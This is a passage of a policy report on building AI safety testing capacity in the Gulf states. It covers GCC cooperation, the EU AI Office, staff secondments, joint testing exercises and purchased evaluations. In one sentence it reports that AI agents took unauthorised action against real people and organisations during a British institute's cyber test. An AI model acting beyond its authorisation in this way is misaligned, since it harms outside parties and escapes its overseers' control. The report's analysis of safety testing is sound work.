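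A complete break is unlikely because the two economies depend heavily on each other, according to analysts quoted in The Standard's *How the UAEs OPEC exit could affect its trade ties*. Governments that distrust each other can still trade, but they would find it much harder to share an unreleased AI model.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE also compete over AI. HUMAIN wants to make Saudi Arabia the world's third-largest provider of AI infrastructure, behind the US and China, and Al-Monitor (2025) described the UAE as a fierce competitor. HUMAIN plans 6.6 gigawatts of data centres by 2034, according to Soliman, while the UAE's campus with the US is due to reach five gigawatts. Both countries need American chips for their data centres and foreign customers to rent the capacity.

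An evaluation would give a competitor valuable information. Testers who draw out a model's full ability learn months before launch how good it is, where it fails and which safeguards break first. If HUMAIN learned in March that the next K2 was poor at office work in Arabic, it could build its June sales campaign around that weakness. A Saudi engineer on the shared staff could pass on the results from memory, without stealing anything.

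Each state's foreign partners would worry about a shared institute too. In September 2026 Saudi Arabia turned to the Chinese developer MiniMax for an Arabic model, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026), while also pursuing large American partnerships. The UAE has promised Washington that it will guard American technology. An American developer that trusted an Emirati tester might not trust one with Saudi colleagues, and MiniMax might have the same concern about Emirati staff.

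US export rules would also make it harder for a shared institute to get advanced chips. The July 2026 rule lets UAE government agencies receive them without a licence, but that exemption would not cover a GCC agency. Soliman notes that the US judges each Gulf country's safeguards separately, so the institute could not rely on the UAE's good standing.

A testing institute's work on shared Arabic prompts, evaluations of Chinese open-weight models and a practice desalination plant would resemble the grid, since every state would benefit and none would have to expose its own systems. A laboratory that held unreleased models and ruled on whether they were safe would be much more like the central bank.

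Testing AI agents inside ministries has the strongest case of any safety work in the Gulf, but it is also the hardest to share. To do it properly, testers need a copy of the ministry's network and a list of what the agent may do there, which together are close to a plan for breaking in. The UAE would not give these to an institute with Saudi staff, and Saudi Arabia would not give them to one with Emirati staff, so each state would need a national team for this work even if a GCC agency existed.

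Reluctance matters much less once a model is public. Anyone can download K2 Horizon, and here the rivalry could even help. A Saudi team would have a strong reason to look for faults that an Emirati team had missed, and the Emiratis could do the same for any ALLaM model that HUMAIN releases. Either team might exaggerate the faults it finds, so a Kuwaiti or Omani team should be able to repeat the test with the same prompts and settings.

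### Could the GCC copy the EU AI Office?

The EU AI Office is the best example of a shared body that does not depend on voluntary cooperation. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It can also restrict the model's sale, order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

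These powers depend on legal arrangements that the GCC lacks. An EU regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, and governments can pass one by a weighted majority, so a single country that wants to protect a favoured developer usually cannot block it. The GCC's secretariat has no comparable authority over companies. Soliman argues that six states can coordinate more easily than 27, which is plausible for power lines and data centres. But any of the six can veto binding rules, and that matters more for such rules than the number of members.

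The Gulf states also have few AI laws for an office to enforce. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), a study of the six national AI strategies, found that governments prefer "soft regulation", meaning strategies and ethical principles, to binding rules. Six ministries would have to agree on rules for developers before a GCC office could punish anyone for breaking them. The EU took more than five years to go from the Commission's first draft of the AI Act to the power to fine these developers.

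The GCC is also a smaller market than the EU, with about 60 million people compared with about 450 million. Its six governments would still have more bargaining power if they bought AI services together, and they could put the same clause on testers' access into all their contracts without a treaty or a GCC agency.

The EU's powers also cover Gulf developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe. Officials in Brussels could therefore have a stronger legal right to examine an Emirati model than anyone in Riyadh or Kuwait City. Developers can also sign a voluntary code of practice that helps them comply with the AI Act's rules on transparency, copyright and safety. None of the 28 companies that had signed by April 2026 came from the Arab region, according to *EU–Arab Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (Pericàs Riera, 2026). If G42 or HUMAIN signed, outsiders would gain a check on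 Gulf developers without the GCC having to create one.

### How a network could begin

A network fits the GCC's record best, and it could begin with two or three states, as the shared power grid began with four. The teams would first agree on perhaps 600 Arabic prompts, 100 from each country, and keep half of them secret. Each team would then run the prompts on the same open-weight model with the same settings and grade the answers itself. If the Omanis marked an answer as dangerous and the Kuwaitis marked it as safe, the cause would be either a difference in dialect or a fault in the grading instructions, and the teams could fix the test before using it on anything important.

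After that, each team would test its own country's unreleased models and ministry agents at home and share only the overall scores. Neighbours should treat those scores as unverified, since they could not check them until a model became public. Once the weights were released, any team could repeat the test, and a large gap between the two results would need an explanation.

Bahrain and Oman could take part with two or three people each, mainly to write and grade prompts. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would first need proper teams, which neither has. A GCC network therefore cannot replace national testing, although it would make small national teams more useful. Much as in Soliman's plan for data centres, national work would come first and connections later. The teams would still have to agree early on how to record attempts, tools and settings.

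## Borrowing expertise from existing institutes

Gulf testing teams would need to learn from experienced testers. Most people who have tested advanced models for a government work in London, Washington, Singapore and a few other cities, and the UAE or Saudi Arabia could borrow some of them before it has its own institute. British or Singaporean testers could spend a year in Abu Dhabi on secondment (a temporary posting to another institution), or Gulf staff could spend a year abroad. Teams could also run a joint test from their own countries, or the Gulf government could pay an independent evaluator to run one.

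### Who controls the people and the results

The table shows how the options would probably work. Institutes publish few details of staff exchanges, so the two columns on secondment are based on how secondments usually work.

| | Specialists come to the Gulf | Gulf staff go abroad | Joint test | Purchased evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff | Their home institute, which the Gulf host repays | The Gulf government | Each institute employs its own team | The evaluator |
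| Who sees the model | The specialists and their Gulf colleagues | The trainees, if the host's contracts with developers allow it | The institute that runs the test, while others may see only the outputs | The evaluator |
| Who owns the results | The Gulf host | The foreign host | The participants jointly | Usually the buyer |
| Who may publish | The Gulf host, though the home institute may want a say | The foreign host | The participants, once they agree on a text | The buyer, unless the contract gives the evaluator that right |

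A seconded tester still works for a foreign government. This makes it easier to report bad results, because a British tester with a job waiting in London can say that K2 Horizon failed a test without fearing for a visa or a career. It is a problem for tests inside ministries, because the UAE might not want a foreign tester to go home knowing its networks' weaknesses. Seconded staff could instead build those tests on a practice network with invented data, and Gulf nationals could run them on the real one.

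An institute that hosts Gulf staff holds confidential information it may be unable to share with them. Developers' contracts may bar outsiders from unreleased models, so a trainee in London would probably work on open-weight models and come home knowing the methods but not the newest results.

### What institutes have promised one another

The agreement that Britain and Australia signed on 25 May 2026 is probably the best model for a Gulf state. Australia was still setting up its institute when it signed, so a Gulf state could sign a similar agreement before its own institute was ready. The British and Australian institutes will share what they learn about frontier models, research new risks together and work on good practice in testing. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the agreement will also "open the door to staff exchanges", but gives no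 numbers, dates or length of stay. The *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not mention staff exchanges.

Australia's agreement with Canada, from March 2026, is more informative because the full text is public. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) lists exchanges of talent among the possible activities, on these terms:

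- Each country pays its own costs, and neither funds the other.
- The agreement does not authorise either country to share classified information.
- Each country treats what it receives as confidential and consults the other before publishing anything about joint work.
- Separate contracts settle any questions of intellectual property.
- Nothing in the agreement is legally binding, and either country can leave with six months' notice.

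A Gulf programme would need different financial terms. Few institutes would lend testers at their own expense to a country as rich as the UAE, so the Gulf side would have to reimburse the testers' salaries under a separate contract. It should also ask for a longer notice period, since its partner could otherwise withdraw suddenly from a two-year programme.

Britain and the US agreed in April 2024 to explore exchanging staff and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). By the end of that year they had gone further, jointly evaluating new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to the UK AI Security Institute's publications list. In June 2026 Britain also promised "exchanges of knowledge and expertise" with Germany's new institute, according to the German-British Chamber of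 Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*.

None of these announcements reports that a tester has moved from one institute to another. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicted that research exchanges would be among the first forms of cooperation because they are relatively cheap. Joint tests are much better documented publicly.

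Saudi nuclear safety offers a clearer precedent for borrowed staff. In April 2014 Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, formally began helping the kingdom create its own regulator (Dalton, 2014, *Finland To Help Saudi Arabia Set Up Nuclear Regulator*). STUK agreed to help design the new body, develop safety regulations, train staff and assist with recruitment over several years, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Finnish experts worked with Saudi colleagues at K.A.CARE, the state body for atomic and renewable energy, according to Arab News' *KSA sets up nuclear regulatory authority*. The UAE went further and hired experienced foreigners to run its nuclear regulator. An AI institute would need the same broad help, because a new team has to write job descriptions and procedures as well as run tests.

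### What a joint test involves

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the international network's third joint test, which examined AI agents. All ten members except the US took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cyberattacks. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

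For the Singaporean part, the teams prepared 156 tasks, most from public test sets. Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. The teams translated the tasks and 132 simulated tools for the agents from English into eight other languages. Singapore then used its own software to run two models on the tasks and sent the records to the other members, who graded those in the languages they knew.

The larger, closed model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight model in about 23%. Two automated judges disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

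A ministry could not use these results to choose an agent. Seah and colleagues did not name the models, and they ran each one only once in each language. With 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points. But the exercise was meant to improve testing methods, and a new team could learn a great deal from a similar one by translating tools, arguing over borderline cases and comparing a machine's grading with their own.

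The languages included Farsi but not Arabic. Grading Arabic would take a Gulf team only 52 hours at ten minutes per record, since two models and 156 tasks produce 312 records. Translation would be harder. If a translator changes a name in a task, the same name has to change in every tool that uses it, and mismatches caused some tools to fail.

A Gulf state would need an invitation to take part. CSIS suggested in 2024 that prospective members should first show they could contribute, and a well-made Arabic test set would do that. A Gulf state could do this work before it had an institute, as Australia did in its first joint tests.

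### Buying an evaluation

Hiring a private evaluator would be quicker than negotiating with another government. Even the British institute works with private evaluators. For example, it worked with Irregular to study how much computing power hacking tests need. For a small Gulf institute, biological tests would be the obvious ones to buy.

The weakness is that the buyer normally controls publication, and here the buyer may also own the developer. An evaluator that hopes for another contract also has a reason to be lenient. The contract could reduce both problems by fixing the fee regardless of the result and letting the evaluator publish a summary after, say, 90 days. It should also require the evaluator to hand over the tasks, code and full records so that someone else can repeat the test.

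The buyer could also ask the evaluator to follow the network's first good-practice guide for outside evaluators, which members completed in July 2026. It covers choosing tests, drawing out a model's full ability, keeping logs and making results comparable, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to work out first which decision a result could change, then start with light tests to see whether longer ones are worthwhile. This advice is useful to buyers as well, because a ministry that would launch an agent whatever its score has no reason to pay for an evaluation.

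### Four levels of engagement

How closely a Gulf team should work with a foreign institute depends on the task. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, set out four levels for the EU AI Office and the British institute, and suggested that other institutes could use them too:

- **Collaboration** means that people from both institutes work on one problem together. It suits urgent or shared problems that involve little sensitive information, particularly if neither institute could solve them alone.
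- **Coordination** means that each institute adjusts its own work so that the results fit together and nobody repeats a test needlessly. It suits institutes with different strengths.
- **Communication** means sharing information without expecting the other side to change its plans.
- **Separation** means working alone, because the information is sensitive, the institutes' priorities differ or cooperation would take more effort than it is worth.

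Secondment in either direction and joint tests of a released model are both collaboration. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that London and Brussels jointly pay for researchers who rotate between their offices. It would be coordination if London and Abu Dhabi only agreed to divide the testing, with one taking the next Kimi model and the other the next K2. Buying an evaluation from a company requires no relationship with another institute, so it counts as separation unless the buyer shares the results.

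Thurnherr and colleagues argue that even Britain and the EU should run pre-deployment tests for sensitive national security threats separately, because secrets are more likely to leak when more people know them. A Gulf trainee in London should therefore expect to be excluded from those tests.

### Why would an established institute agree?

The lending institute would be giving up expertise, its scarcest resource, so it would want something in return. The Gulf's best offer is testing models in Arabic, since weaknesses in Arabic endanger British users too. Access to Gulf open-weight models is a weaker offer because the UK can already download K2 Horizon, but access to the next K2 before its release would be worth more.

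Diplomacy may matter as much as the technical work. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from the British institute and that Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The Gulf states have growing ties with the same countries. According to AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI*, the UAE announced a €40 billion investment package for Germany in September, and MGX is a partner in plans for up to three gigawatts of AI computing in France. A government that receives this much money may find it hard to refuse a request for four testers, but its diplomats might then agree to a programme that its own institute considers a poor use of staff.

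The British institute might well object to hosting foreign trainees. CSIS warned that even ordinary cooperation takes up staff time. The institute also had a security problem in 2026, when AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. It has since changed the security of its testing environment but says more work remains, so this may be a bad time to let trainees into it.

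Washington could object as well. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the American center would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Because of the Gulf's ties with China, the US might not want a British tester who has examined unreleased American models to work in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. The lending institute could send only people who have worked solely on public models, or make others wait a year before going. Either rule would exclude some of the best candidates.

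The human-rights objection is hardest to answer when the borrowed staff are cyber specialists, because people who learn to test a model's hacking skill also learn something about hacking. In 2021 the US Justice Department announced that three former members of American intelligence or the military would pay about $1.7 million to resolve criminal charges over hacking services they had provided for the UAE government. An institute lending staff would reasonably worry that a security agency might move its trainees to other work. The institute could limit the programme to Arabic safeguards and the defence of ministry agents, keep the hardest attack tests at home, and reserve the right to recall its staff.

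Singapore may therefore be an easier first partner than Britain. Its institute already does the kind of work a Gulf team would start with, and because it has less experience with the most sensitive tests, it has less knowledge to protect.

### Ties that already exist

Saudi Arabia and the UAE already take part in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. For the 2025 edition, Saudi Arabia nominated Fahad Albalawi of SDAIA to the advisory panel, and the UAE nominated Marwan Alserkal of its Ministry of Cabinet Affairs (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). Both countries also nominated members for the next edition.

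The Saudi role was smaller than the headline of Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests. Panel members "provided technical feedback only", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and were also tasked with promoting the findings at home, according to the UK government's list of members, *International AI Safety Report*. Still, the British institute coordinated the interim report in 2024, so officials in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi may already know people there.

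In February 2026 Saudi Arabia became the first Arab state to join the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which the OECD hosts. SDAIA's president said one aim was to extend the monitoring of AI risks to the Middle East, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026). The UAE is not among the members listed in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Members pay €20,000 a year and must show that they play a proactive role in responsible AI "grounded in human rights". New members need the consensus of existing ones, so Britain, Canada and the other members accepted the Saudi application despite any misgivings. But sitting in meetings with Saudi officials is a much smaller step than training Saudi cyber testers.

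CSIS suggested that the testing network work through bodies such as GPAI with countries not ready to join, so Saudi Arabia could propose a joint Arabic test through GPAI. The UAE has a separate scientific contact in Tuka Alhanai of New York University Abu Dhabi. She is one of two members from the Arab region on the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly Appoints Dr. Tuka Alhanai to Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026).

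### Eight specialists and twelve trainees

Suppose the UAE arranges a two-year programme with eight foreign specialists and twelve trainees of its own. Four specialists come for the first year and the other four for the second, so the lenders give up at most four people at a time. Several institutes could share the burden.

| Months | Trainees | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | All twelve repeat a published test on an open-weight model | Teach and check the work |
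| 4–9 | Six go abroad, and six test ministry agents on practice networks | Lead the tests in the UAE |
| 10–15 | The two groups swap places | The second four arrive in month 13 |
| 16–21 | All twelve run evaluations at home, including one of K2 Horizon | Review plans and grading |
| 22–24 | The team evaluates a new model by itself | Read only the finished report |

The lenders would give up eight years of specialists' work. If each trainee abroad took up a fifth of an experienced tester's time for six months, supervision would use another 1.2 years. If the trainees worked at half an experienced tester's speed, they would contribute three years of work in return. The lenders' net loss would be 6.2 years of work, or about £800,000 at the cost of a mid-level British tester. The UAE could easily reimburse them, but the money would help only if the lenders could find replacements.

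By the end, the UAE should have:

- a permanent team with a director, a legal mandate and a budget for at least three more years;
- eight or more trainees who have each led an evaluation;
- practice networks, an Arabic test set and instructions that a newcomer could follow;
- published reports on at least two open-weight models, one of them Emirati;
- written agreements that give the team access to domestic developers' unreleased models.

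Expecting eight of the twelve trainees to stay may be too optimistic. If one in four left each year, only about seven would remain after two years, so the contract might require two years' service after the training.

A partner institute should also repeat the team's final evaluation. If both teams ran each of 50 tasks once and scored around 40%, their results could differ by as much as 19 points by chance, so they would need to run each task several times before concluding that the trainees had made a mistake.

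### What a government cannot borrow

Foreign specialists who moved to Riyadh would lose their access to closed American models, because their home institute has that access under its own agreements with developers.

Visiting experts also go home. In 2022, eight years after STUK began its work, the Saudi nuclear regulator was still buying help from abroad. Lee reported in *Export of Research Reactor Technology to Saudi Arabia... Support for Regulatory Development* that the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety had won the regulator's tender for procedures and technical support on research reactors. This does not mean that the Finnish training failed, since a different kind of reactor may need different expertise. But AI models change much faster than reactors, so a team that could only repeat its visitors' tests would soon need outside help again.

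The Korean contract also shows that a country lending expertise can have commercial interests. South Korea was then exporting research-reactor technology to the kingdom and hoped to win a far larger order for power reactors. An American or British institute helping a Gulf state test models might likewise belong to a government that wants to sell that state American or British AI.

Visiting experts also can't give a Gulf institute authority over domestic developers. A Finnish or British expert can explain why HUMAIN should hand over a model before release or delay a launch after a bad result, but only the Saudi government can make it do either. The government should establish both powers before the first specialists arrive, because otherwise the specialists could spend much of their year waiting for a model to test.
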